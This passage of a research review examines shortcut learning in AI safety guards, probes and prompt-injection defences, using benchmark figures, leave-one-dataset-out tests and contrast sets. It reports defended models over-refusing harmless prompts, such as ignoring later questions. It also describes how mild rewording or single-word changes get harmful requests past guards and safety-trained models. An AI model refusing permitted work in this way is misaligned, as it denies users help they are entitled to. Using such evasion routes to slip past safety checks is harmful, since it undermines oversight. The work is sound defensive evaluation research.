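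Tasawong and colleagues also compared WildGuard's performance on six benchmarks with the keywords in each. Its precision was 98.4% on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary. XSTest's harmless prompts have a similar mix of keywords to the harmless prompts in WildGuard's training data. On OR-Bench, where harmless prompts contain many more words associated with harm, precision was 39.9%. The team takes this as a sign of keyword bias, although precision also depends on how common harmful prompts are in each benchmark.

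The same figures are evidence that WildGuard uses more than keywords. On average, 36% of the words in XSTest's harmful prompts are associated with the harmless label, compared with 10% in WildGuard's harmful training prompts. A guard that mostly counted keywords would pass many of the XSTest prompts, but WildGuard caught 91.5% of them.

Removing the influence of keywords proved harder than removing that of refusals. For each prompt, the team gave WildGuard a second version with the words shuffled, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. They then subtracted a fraction of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. These are the averages over the six benchmarks with no correction and with the correction at full strength:

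| WildGuard | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 93.6% | 69.2% | 79.6% |
| Less influence from words associated with harm | 86.3% | 75.0% | 80.2% |
| Less influence from words associated with harmlessness | 95.0% | 65.1% | 77.2% |

Each correction reduced one kind of error and increased the other, much as changing the threshold would. This fits Joshi and colleagues' distinction, because many keywords carry real information about harm. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that builders need to address the problem during training.

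Their study shows a keyword shortcut in two classifiers that read prompts. They didn't test whether a screened model would have answered the extra prompts that the classifiers let through. A hundred stray words after a prompt might also confuse the model, in which case some of the classifiers' misses would do no harm.

### Probes that read the form of a prompt

Some builders train a small classifier, called a probe, on the screened model's own activations instead of using a separate guard model. A probe takes little compute to run and often scores almost perfectly on held-out data. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examined what such probes learn, using seven open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

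For each probe, the team combined up to 500 harmful prompts from one collection with up to 500 harmless prompts from another, and kept 20% for testing. Every probe was more than 98% accurate. The team then trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method, on counts of words and short phrases in the same prompts. It scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Because this classifier did nearly as well on most combinations, the probes' high accuracy is little evidence that they detect harm.

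The team next had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content in the harmful prompts with something innocent, while keeping the grammar the same and the length about the same. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the innocent prompts from two of the collections, the probes recognised 83% to 100% as harmless. False alarms on harmless requests therefore depended largely on phrasing.

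The probes also relied on vocabulary. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words. Using activations from other layers did not fix the poor performance on unfamiliar data, and more complex probes still failed on most of the harmless prompts that kept the original form.

Two features of the design may exaggerate the problem. First, each probe's harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, so it could do well by distinguishing the two datasets' styles. That shortcut is less available to a guard trained on a large, mixed corpus. Second, GPT-4o was told to use innocent words that resembled the originals, and one example in its instructions changes "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Some of the resulting prompts may have been too strange to count as ordinary harmless requests.

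Wang and colleagues argue that the shortcut is mainly a flaw in the probe rather than in the screened model whose activations it reads. When they asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of them, without training on examples from these datasets.

But that test used the original prompts, not the innocent ones with the same form, so the models might also have relied on surface cues, which still matched the correct answers. A model can also correctly label a request as harmful when asked and still comply with it. The study therefore shows that the classifier uses a shortcut, but not whether the model does. In the team's plots of the activations, harmful prompts and their innocent versions lay close together, so a prompt's form at least strongly influences the signal that a probe reads.

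*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop in its probes' AUC, from 1.0 to below 0.10, after the researchers removed the most predictive words. The remaining cues led the probes to rank most harmful prompts as safer than harmless ones. However, some predictive words are part of what makes a request harmful, so removing them may also have made some requests harmless.

### Surface cues in trained defences

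The most detailed study of shortcuts in the screened model concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a language model processes, such as a web page. Developers can fine-tune the model to resist these instructions or place an external guard in front of it. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on harmless prompts.

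The fine-tuned models were versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with two methods, StruQ and SecAlign. The team gave them and several external guards 113 harmless prompts containing words that are common in attacks. For the external guards, they also tested the same prompts with those words removed. These are the shares of harmless prompts that each system classed as attacks:

| System | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack-related words | Same prompts, words removed |
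|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3, no added defence | 2.2% | 7.1% | – |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% | – |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 0.0% | 15.9% | – |
| Mistral, no added defence | 0.9% | 2.7% | – |
| Mistral with StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% | – |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 0.1% | 0.0% | – |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |

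Two external guards had the largest increases, of 40 and 49 percentage points. The fine-tuned models had increases of at most 16 points, and Mistral with SecAlign had none. The last column shows that removing the words undid most of the increase for ProtectAI but only about a fifth for Lakera, so something else about the 113 prompts must have caused most of Lakera's extra false alarms.

The team ran the models and guards on the same prompts but published only separate rates for each. Lakera wrongly flagged about 66 of the 113 prompts and Llama 3 with SecAlign flagged 18, so all 18 could be among the 66, or none of them. These errors are also false alarms, not attacks that both a guard and a model missed. The fine-tuned models also had to classify each prompt as an attack or not, which may not match how they would respond to a user.

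In a second experiment, which measured the models' behaviour more directly, Li and colleagues put two unrelated, harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted a refusal whenever the response lacked an answer to one of them. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second questions. The team concludes that the model had learned to treat later text as suspicious because attacks in the training data tend to come after the legitimate request.

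The Llama result may have another explanation, because the prompt format put the second question in a separate field for data, where StruQ trains a model not to follow instructions. Ignoring the question could be what the developers intended. But the Mistral prompts contained both questions in a single instruction, and the effect was still large. Mistral with StruQ failed to answer 2% of the first questions and 62% of the second, and with SecAlign it failed to answer 1% and 90%. When each prompt had five questions, Mistral without a defence responded at a steady rate, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

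The excessive refusals in these experiments are inconvenient but not dangerous. Other work suggests the same kind of training can also leave models open to attacks that lack the familiar cues. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that models trained to resist prompt injection missed 73% to 86% of attacks designed to avoid the learned shortcuts, while refusing 25% to 71% of harmless content. *Safety Mirage* describes a similar problem in models that take both images and text. Changing a single word in a harmful question could be enough to get a safety-trained model to answer it, and the models also refused harmless questions.

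*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests how refusal training can produce such shortcuts in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Formatting and alarming words are simple features that predict well when the model should refuse in the training data, so the model learns them first. Its training error then becomes so small, or its reward so close to the maximum, that further training does little to teach it to recognise harmful intent.

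If this is right, a guard trained on similar prompts could pick up the same features for the same reason, even if its developers had no contact with the model's developers. However, the paper presents this mechanism as an intuition and applies it only to the model. None of the three works counts the cases where a model and its guard fail together.

### When a predictive cue has little effect

A guard doesn't always use a cue that predicts the labels in a dataset. Demirkiran and Ernstberger, who work at the security company Kontext, tested this in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026). They studied guards for AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, and the guard decides whether to allow each step before the agent takes it.

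The study used 1,220 recorded steps from a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The benchmark encloses the planted text in a fixed marker. All 352 unsafe steps had the marker in their history, but so did 321 of the 868 safe ones. A rule that blocked every step with the marker in its history would catch all the unsafe steps and have an F1 of 69%, without using any information about what the agent was about to do.

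The pair prompted Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to act as a guard, and it seemed to follow this rule. It blocked 74% of the safe steps with the marker and only 0.4% of those without it. To test whether the marker was responsible, the pair replaced it with different wording in 64 steps, half of them safe, and ran each version three times. With the new wording, Haiku blocked the safe steps 16.7 percentage points less often. A control that changed only the formatting lowered the rate by 3.1 points.

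The marker's wording therefore had some effect, but a much smaller one than the original 74-point gap. Steps with and without the marker also differ in what the user asked for, what the agent had read and how risky the step was, and Haiku may have responded to those differences. Haiku still blocked every unsafe step, so the edit changed only its false alarms.

Replacing the marker had less effect on the other guards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had blocked safe steps with the marker 10.5 percentage points more often than those without it, but its overall blocking rate stayed the same after the replacement. A compressed version of TS-Guard, a model built for this task, changed its decision on 3 of the 64 steps.

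The test used only 64 steps, and nobody independently checked that the edited steps were equivalent to the originals. The new wording also stated even more clearly that the enclosed text came from an untrusted source, so a guard that blocked a step whenever it saw such a warning would have passed the test without examining the step itself.

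## What does testing on a dataset left out of training reveal?

Most of the researchers who found shortcuts in safety classifiers suspected a particular cue and designed a test for it. A builder who doesn't suspect any particular cue can leave a whole dataset out of training and test the classifier on that. If the classifier relies on quirks of its training datasets, it should do worse on one from another source. But the test won't expose a shortcut that also works on the left-out dataset, and a lower score doesn't show why the classifier did worse.

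### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, a builder with ten datasets trains ten classifiers, each on a different set of nine, and tests each one on the dataset left out of its training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this method to classifiers that detect harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Fomin works at the security company Zenity and published the paper at a conference workshop, where review is usually lighter than at the conference itself.

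He combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. Two datasets used the same instructions to the model, so he merged them and had 17 to leave out of training, one at a time. His classifiers were probes on the activations of four language models.

For comparison, he also split the pooled examples into five parts and tested a probe on each part after training it on the other four. This cross-validation is an in-distribution test because every dataset contributes to both training and testing.

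| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on left-out datasets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six of the datasets have their own held-out test splits, and the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.997 on those splits, so it ranked a harmless example above a malicious one about 3 times in 1,000, compared with 88 times in 1,000 on the left-out datasets.

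The gap in accuracy varied widely among those six datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy on held-out split | Accuracy when left out |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
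| Deepset | Prompt injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Prompt injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples, and Deepset's test split has only 116 examples, so its small gap could be due to chance. The held-out scores did not predict which datasets would lose the most accuracy when left out of training. Mosscap had the highest held-out score, but its accuracy fell by 20 points.

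The results depended on the language model too. When Fomin left out InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama's activations caught 98.9% of them and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

### Dataset identity as a shortcut

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious examples and five contain only harmless ones. In these 11, the dataset alone determines an example's label. A probe could learn that anything in the style of Enron's emails is harmless without learning to recognise an attack.

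Fomin trained a classifier to predict from the activations which dataset each example came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets.

A classifier could score well on this benchmark by recognizing which dataset each prompt came from, without examining what the prompt asks for. Based on the published counts, a rule that identified every example's dataset and assigned that dataset's more common label would be right on about 90% of the benchmark. Ranking examples by the share of malicious ones in their dataset would give an AUC of about 0.97.

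But the Llama probe must have learned something that separates malicious from harmless examples within Jayavibhav. Half of that dataset is malicious, so a probe that knew only which dataset an example came from would be right about half the time, and the Llama probe was right on 94.5% of the held-out split. A probe trained on the other datasets didn't learn enough of this distinction. Across five datasets with a real mix of labels, the average gap in accuracy was 12.5 points.

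### Why do the scores fall?

Fomin looked for the features responsible. He used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text and often easier to interpret than the raw numbers. For each feature j he compared its weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight when he left out dataset i, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾:

retention = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i.

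A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5, so that leaving out some dataset cut its weight by more than half. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when he left out Jayavibhav. Of the 50 features with the largest weights in the Llama classifier, 14 counted as shortcuts. The count would be 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 and 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

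Removing all 14 shortcut features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

He also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight and penalising the classifier for retaining information about the source. They changed average accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the activations that best predicted the dataset. This raised accuracy by 21 points on one set of email attacks but lowered it by 34 on InjecAgent. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Information about the source seems to overlap with information about harm, which would make it hard to remove one without the other.

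A left-out dataset can also be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Mosscap is the benchmark's only collection of password-extraction attempts, so leaving it out removes every example of that attack from training. A classifier with no shortcut might still need to see a few examples before it could recognise the attack.

Leaving a dataset out may even create a shortcut. Two datasets besides Enron contain attacks hidden in emails, and nearly all of their examples are malicious. Without Enron, most of the emails in training are probably attacks, so a probe could learn to treat the email format as a sign of an attack and then flag Enron's harmless messages. The probe the builder deploys will be trained on all the datasets, unlike those in a leave-one-out test, so it would be less likely to make that mistake. Fomin didn't test this explanation.

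Accuracy in the table also assumes a threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some left-out datasets to 0.73 for another. The AUC of 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, so it can fall just because some probes give higher scores than others. Differences between probes can't explain the whole drop, because the AUC within single datasets fell as low as 0.655.

### Guard models on unfamiliar data

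Fine-tuning a guard model takes far longer than training a probe, so repeating it for every left-out dataset is expensive. A cheaper design is to train on one dataset and test on several. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, did this with ARBITER, a guard that writes out the best case for a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt before choosing. They later did the same with a faster guard, LR-Guard, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*. These are LR-Guard's F1 scores, with in-distribution results in bold:

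| Training data | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aegis 2.0 | **88.0%** | 82.9% | 70.4% |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3% | **88.9%** | 69.3% |
| ToxicChat | 79.4% | 73.8% | **83.7%** |

The fair comparison is down each column, because F1 depends on how many harmful prompts a test set contains. In every column, the guard trained on that column's dataset does best, by 6 to 15 points. ARBITER's scores show much the same pattern, with gaps of 5 to 16 points.

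Some of a guard's drop in score on a left-out dataset may come from the labels. ToxicChat labels real conversations for toxicity, while Aegis uses its own list of safety risks. A guard that learned one definition correctly will lose points under another, even if it uses no shortcut.

Probes did far worse in a similar test. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, then tested it on three datasets left out of its training. The probes recognised 79% to 95% of the harmless prompts, but at most 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. Probes trained on harmful examples from ForbiddenQuestions did worst, catching at most 8% of the HarmBench prompts.

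The form of the prompts is one possible cause. AdvBench contains commands, such as a request to suggest ways of getting firearms illegally, and the harmless training prompts were also mostly instructions. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would classify AdvBench's prompts as harmless. By contrast, Tasawong and colleagues found that harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data were more often commands. If the same cue is associated with opposite labels in two datasets, training on one and testing on the other should expose a classifier's reliance on it.

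A change of format can have an even larger effect. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including conversations and records of an AI agent's actions, and fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on the result. Its average F1 changed by only 0.35 points on standard prompt and response benchmarks, but rose by 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or safety policies. Two guards with nearly equal scores on familiar tests can therefore score very differently on unfamiliar ones. However, the original guard was built to check prompts and responses, so its low scores on the unfamiliar benchmarks may reflect missing skills more than shortcuts.

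A builder can also write new prompts instead of leaving out an old dataset. Young (2025) tested ten guards in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. All ten did worse on 145 new prompts than on 1,300 public ones, and Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. But only ten of the new prompts were harmless, compared with about 500 of the public ones. The larger Llama Guard 3 missed most harmful prompts in both sets, so the smaller share of harmless prompts accounts for nearly all of its 26-point drop.

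### When the left-out dataset has the same shortcut

Suppose a builder has ten datasets, and violent words agree with the label on 99.9% of the examples in each. A classifier that relies entirely on those words will have an error rate of 0.1% on whichever dataset she leaves out of training, the same as on an ordinary held-out test. Yet the density-ratio bound allows the error to reach 30% in deployment if the words and the label disagree that often there. Fomin acknowledges that the method understates the gap when datasets share a methodology.

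Many safety datasets left out of a classifier's training still share origins with its training data. LR-Guard's developers describe WildJailbreak as out-of-domain for the version trained on WildGuardMix. That version reached an F1 of 97.85% on WildJailbreak, well above its score on WildGuardMix's own test set. But *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix as sister datasets from the same developer. GPT-4 wrote WildJailbreak's direct harmful prompts, and a method called WildTeaming disguised them with tactics collected from real jailbreaks. According to *aiXamine* (2025), WildGuard's developers also used WildTeaming to disguise prompts in their test set.

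The score is also less impressive than it looks, because harmful prompts are common in WildJailbreak. Of the 2,210 prompts that Fomin used, 90.5% are harmful. If LR-Guard's developers used the same set, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 95%.

Fomin's own benchmark contains another pair of similar datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that both overuse alarming phrases and contain many near-duplicates. When Fomin left them out of training one at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of their prompts. When he left out both together, it caught 44.6%. The probe had already missed more than half of HarmBench when only that dataset was left out, so HarmBench alone can't account for the whole drop. The probe's 90.8% score on AdvBench must have depended partly on having HarmBench in training. The two datasets may share a shortcut, but they are also the benchmark's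 only collections of direct harmful requests, so a probe trained without either had few examples of such requests to learn from.

Leaving out a topic is a weaker test than leaving out a dataset. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a test in which researchers removed four risk topics from WildGuardMix's training data. In three of the four cases, their guard did about as well as it did with the full data, and they conclude that it had learned general signs of unsafe behaviour. But WildGuard's developers generated the synthetic harmful prompts with one pipeline, giving GPT-4 a different topic and definition each time. Any habits in GPT-4's phrasing would remain in the other topics, so a guard that relied on those habits would also pass this test.

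Public datasets also share material. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) explains that BeaverTails' creators built it from HH-RLHF, and *AprielGuard* (2025) lists SafeRLHF as a sibling project of BeaverTails. A builder who leaves out only BeaverTails may still be training on closely related data. Training on WildGuardMix and testing on GR-Train, or the reverse, would also reveal little about refusal wording, because Feng and colleagues found almost no harmful refusals in either.

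Testers can improve a held-out test by leaving out related datasets together. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), researchers trained on four jailbreak collections and tested on five others, including both AdvBench and HarmBench. Testers can also choose a test set in which a likely cue no longer predicts the label, though this works only for cues that someone has already thought of. One of the test sets in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) includes harmless prompts with wording typical of attacks, so a detector that relies on such wording will raise false alarms.

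For a two-layer system, the builder would also need to run the screened model on the left-out dataset and count the joint misses. But leaving a dataset out of the classifier's training doesn't remove it from the model's. NVIDIA used Aegis 2.0 prompts to teach Nemotron 3 Nano to refuse. If a builder left Aegis 2.0 out of her classifier's training and then tested both the classifier and Nemotron on it, Nemotron might have already seen the prompts in training. It would probably refuse more of them than it would new prompts, making the count of joint misses too low.

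## Can contrast sets expose a shared shortcut?

A contrast set is a small group of near-identical examples, edited so that the correct label changes. The builder changes only one thing in a text and compares the answers. This tests for a particular shortcut more precisely than leaving a dataset out of training, where she has little control over how the texts differ from the rest. If every version contains violent words, a classifier that relies entirely on those words can't tell the versions apart. She can also run the screened model on the same texts to see whether both systems respond to an edit in the same way.

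### How experts wrote the first contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) define a contrast set for a text x in an existing test set as a sample of texts x′ within a small distance of x, d(x, x′) < ε, together with their correct labels. These texts usually have a different label from x. The team relied on expert judgment instead of a formula to assess distance. A model's contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it gets every example right, including the original.

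The team wrote contrast sets for ten datasets. They were language researchers who knew the datasets well and in most cases had created them. One edit turned a negative film review into a positive one by changing only a few phrases. The team advises against checking a model's answers while writing, because that would tailor the edits to one model's mistakes. For most datasets an edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took 17 to 50 hours.

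These are the results for four of the datasets, with models that were at or near the best available at the time:

| Task | Accuracy on original test | Accuracy on edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Is a film review positive or negative? | 93.8% | 84.2% | 77.8% |
| Does an argument support a claim? | 90.3% | 85.7% | 78.8% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1% | 71.1% | 59.0% |
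| Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4% | 61.1% | 30.1% |

Model scores fell on all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The edited examples weren't much harder for people. When the researchers tested themselves on four of the datasets, using examples others had written, they scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited ones.

On the film reviews, the model was wrong on 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited versions, and it made at least one mistake in 22.2% of the pairs. The first two figures add up to almost exactly the third, so if the reviews the team edited were typical of the test set, the model hardly ever got both reviews in a pair wrong. In nearly every failed pair, then, it gave both reviews the same label.

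### Why a shortcut gets half of each pair right

Take a pair of texts, x and x′, in which the edit changes the intended property and leaves the shortcut alone:

C(x) ≠ C(x′), S(x) = S(x′).

The shortcut classifier outputs S, so it gives both texts the same answer, which is right for one text and wrong for the other. Over any number of such pairs, its accuracy is exactly 50% and its consistency is zero, even if its held-out score is perfect.

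This works because every pair contains exactly one conflict case, even if such cases are rare in the corpus. The builder also knows which example in each pair is the conflict case.

Real classifiers fall somewhere in between. If a classifier follows the shortcut in a share a of the pairs and the intended property in the rest, then

accuracy = 1 − a/2

consistency = 1 − a.

With a = 20%, accuracy is still 90%, while consistency is 80%. Consistency also distinguishes a shortcut from guessing. A classifier that flips a coin for each text is also 50% accurate, but it gets both texts right in a quarter of the pairs.

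A score of exactly 50% doesn't identify the shortcut, though. A classifier that relies on the topic, length or question form would get the same score if the edit left that feature unchanged too. So would a classifier that flags everything, although its poor held-out score would reveal the problem. To find out which feature the classifier relies on, the builder needs the opposite edit, which changes the suspected shortcut but not the label.

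### One pair from start to finish

The builder starts with "How do I kill a Python process?", which is harmless. She changes the object to get "How do I kill a person?", which is harmful. Both contain the violent word "kill". She then replaces "kill" in each text with milder wording, which doesn't change the labels.

| Text | Harmful? | Violent word? | Intended classifier | Shortcut classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
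| How do I kill a Python process? | No | Yes | Passes | Flags |
| How do I kill a person? | Yes | Yes | Flags | Flags |
| How do I end a Python process? | No | No | Passes | Passes |
| How do I end a person's life? | Yes | No | Flags | Passes |

The two "kill" questions differ only in harm, as do the two "end" questions. Within each of these pairs, only the intended classifier changes its answer. The two questions about a Python process differ only in the violent word, as do the two about a person. Within each of these pairs, only the shortcut classifier changes its answer. The pair about a person matters most for safety because the shortcut classifier lets the "end" question through even though it is harmful.

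The refusal test by Feng and colleagues was an edit of this second kind, since it added a refusal and left the harmful content unchanged. Another example comes from *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), which examines guards in systems that look up documents and add them to the prompt. Adding harmless Wikipedia articles pushed the guards' verdicts towards "safe". This reduced false alarms on harmless questions, including some from XSTest, but it also made the guards miss harmful ones. A builder who tried the edit only on harmless prompts would have seen an improvement.

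Some verdicts will change after almost any edit because the text's score was close to the threshold. The builder can check for this with a control edit that should make no difference, such as replacing "How do I" with "How can I". She should also record the classifier's score, since removing "kill" might lower it from 0.99 to 0.55 without changing the verdict.

### Running both systems on the same pairs

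To test for a shared shortcut, the builder writes each harmful request in two wordings, one with violent words and one without. She gives both wordings to the classifier and the model it screens. She then counts the requests for which both systems stop the violent wording but let the mild one through.

Suppose she does this with 100 requests, both systems stop all the violent wordings, and each lets through 40 of the mild ones. These are three of the possible results:

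| | Both change | Only classifier changes | Only model changes | Neither changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No overlap | 0 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Independent | 16 | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| Strong overlap | 36 | 4 | 4 | 56 |

The two systems' separate scores are the same in every row, but the number of mild requests that get past both ranges from 0 to 36.

A joint change is direct evidence of a shared shortcut because the builder's edit caused it. Joint misses on an ordinary test could come from wrong labels or from requests that are hard for any system. In a contrast set, the request is the same in both wordings, and both systems stopped it in one of them. If control edits cause few joint changes, the violent words are the likely explanation, even in the middle row, where both systems depend on those words for the same 16 requests. The comparison with independence also shows whether the two systems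 tend to depend on the words for the same requests.

Two low scores on a contrast set are much weaker evidence of a shared shortcut, because the systems may be making opposite mistakes. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests models on 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. If partial refusals count as refusals, Llama 2 with its original system prompt was right on 67% of the 450 prompts and Mistral 7B without a system prompt on 71%. But Llama 2 refused all the harmful prompts and 149 harmless ones, while Mistral answered 128 harmful prompts and refused only four harmless ones, so they shared at most four errors.

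The screened model doesn't output a label, so someone has to decide whether each response is a refusal. Röttger and colleagues did this by hand, with two annotations per response, and compared the results with automatic methods. A search for typical refusal phrases wrongly counted GPT-4's reply to a question about disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal, because the reply began by saying sorry to hear about the hamster. Errors like this would make the model's behavior appear to change between two wordings when it hadn't. Since a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time, the builder needs several responses to each wording.

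No published study appears to have counted how often a model and its guard both change their answers on minimally edited pairs. Li and colleagues tested models and guards on the same prompts with attack-related words, but they published only separate rates. Karne's experiment with blunt and softer wordings comes closest, though its edits were looser than those in a contrast set. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them when they were softer. Llama Guard 3 let through 321 of these in a wording that Gemma answered. It missed only about 40 of all the blunt versions, so it must have flagged at least about 280 of the 321 when they were blunt. Both systems therefore changed their answers on at least 80% of the 344 requests. For Qwen3Guard, the same calculation gives at least about 235, or 68%.

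### HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) brought contrast pairs to content moderation through tests for hate speech detection. The team asked 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate what moderation systems get wrong, then drew up 29 tests from the interviews and earlier research. Eighteen contain hateful statements, and the other 11 contain harmless statements made by minimally editing hateful ones, such as changing "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants". Five annotators checked every case, and the team dropped those with unclear labels, which left 3,728 cases.

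The team fine-tuned BERT-base on two collections of tweets. The two classifiers had nearly equal macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels) on held-out tweets, at 70.8% and 70.3%, although each was tested on its own collection. On HateCheck, the classifiers differed widely but shared one weakness. The table also includes two commercial systems, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

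| Test cases | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All hateful cases | 75.5% | 65.5% | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All harmless cases | 36.0% | 48.5% | 48.2% | 86.6% |
| Neutral statements that name a protected group | 20.6% | 58.7% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |

Three of the four systems flagged nearly all the negated hate, which suggests that the hateful phrase triggered them regardless of the "no". SiftNinja passed nearly all of it, but it also passed 91% of the hateful statements, so its high score on the harmless statements is little evidence that it can interpret negation. A test therefore needs both halves of each pair.

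HateCheck can only find weaknesses that its creators chose to test for. They left out humour, for example, because the people they interviewed and earlier researchers disagreed about when a joke is hateful. Gardner and colleagues describe contrast sets as having only negative predictive power, meaning that failure reveals a weakness but success doesn't prove that the model has learned the task. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) expands the suite to ten languages, with up to 27 tests in each. HateCheck also stops being an independent test if builders train on it. When Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a classifier on it in *Checking HateCheck* (2022), the classifier overfitted to HateCheck's kind of data and did worse on ordinary hate speech datasets.

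### XSTest and current guards

XSTest applied the same approach to language models' refusals. It has 25 harmless prompts of each of ten types, including words with two meanings ("execute a plan"), figures of speech ("kill time"), definitions and questions about fictional characters. It pairs each one with a harmful prompt made by a minimal edit, though in four of the types two harmless prompts share one harmful counterpart. Llama 2 with its original system prompt did worst on harmless prompts about violence in a safe setting, such as a video game, fully refusing 24 of the 25 and partly refusing the last.

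Current guards do very well on XSTest. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* reports an F1 of 95.26% for the version of LR-Guard trained on WildGuardMix, with false alarms on 4% of the harmless prompts. On the full set of 450 prompts, those figures work out to ten false alarms and nine missed harmful prompts. The rates that Tasawong and colleagues published for WildGuard imply three false alarms and 17 misses.

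Neither result includes consistency, but the error counts put bounds on it. LR-Guard got between 89% and 96% of the 250 pairs wholly right, depending on how its 19 errors were distributed across the pairs. A guard that relied mainly on alarming words could not score that high, so the contrast set gives fairly reassuring evidence about this shortcut in short English questions.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reveals each XSTest prompt from left to right, a tenth at a time, and tracks the guards' scores. Existing guards' scores often jumped from low to near certainty when a single fragment appeared, which the researchers take as a sign that guards react to short fragments that look unsafe. But one word often decides the label in a minimal pair. In "How do I kill a person?", a jump at "person" would be correct, while a jump at "kill" would suggest a shortcut.

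Language models that screen themselves do worse. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) tested models with various added defences and found that they consistently refused XSTest's harmless prompts more often than ordinary ones. So researchers already run both guards and screened models on these prompts. If they published the answers to each prompt instead of overall rates, others could count the joint changes without more testing.

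Those joint changes would mostly concern false alarms. Both prompts in each XSTest pair contain alarming words or phrases, so wording and actual harm conflict only in the harmless prompts. A classifier could get a perfect score and still pass every harmful request phrased in mild language. A builder also cannot infer one kind of error from the other. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found practically no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones.

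### Pairs in mild language

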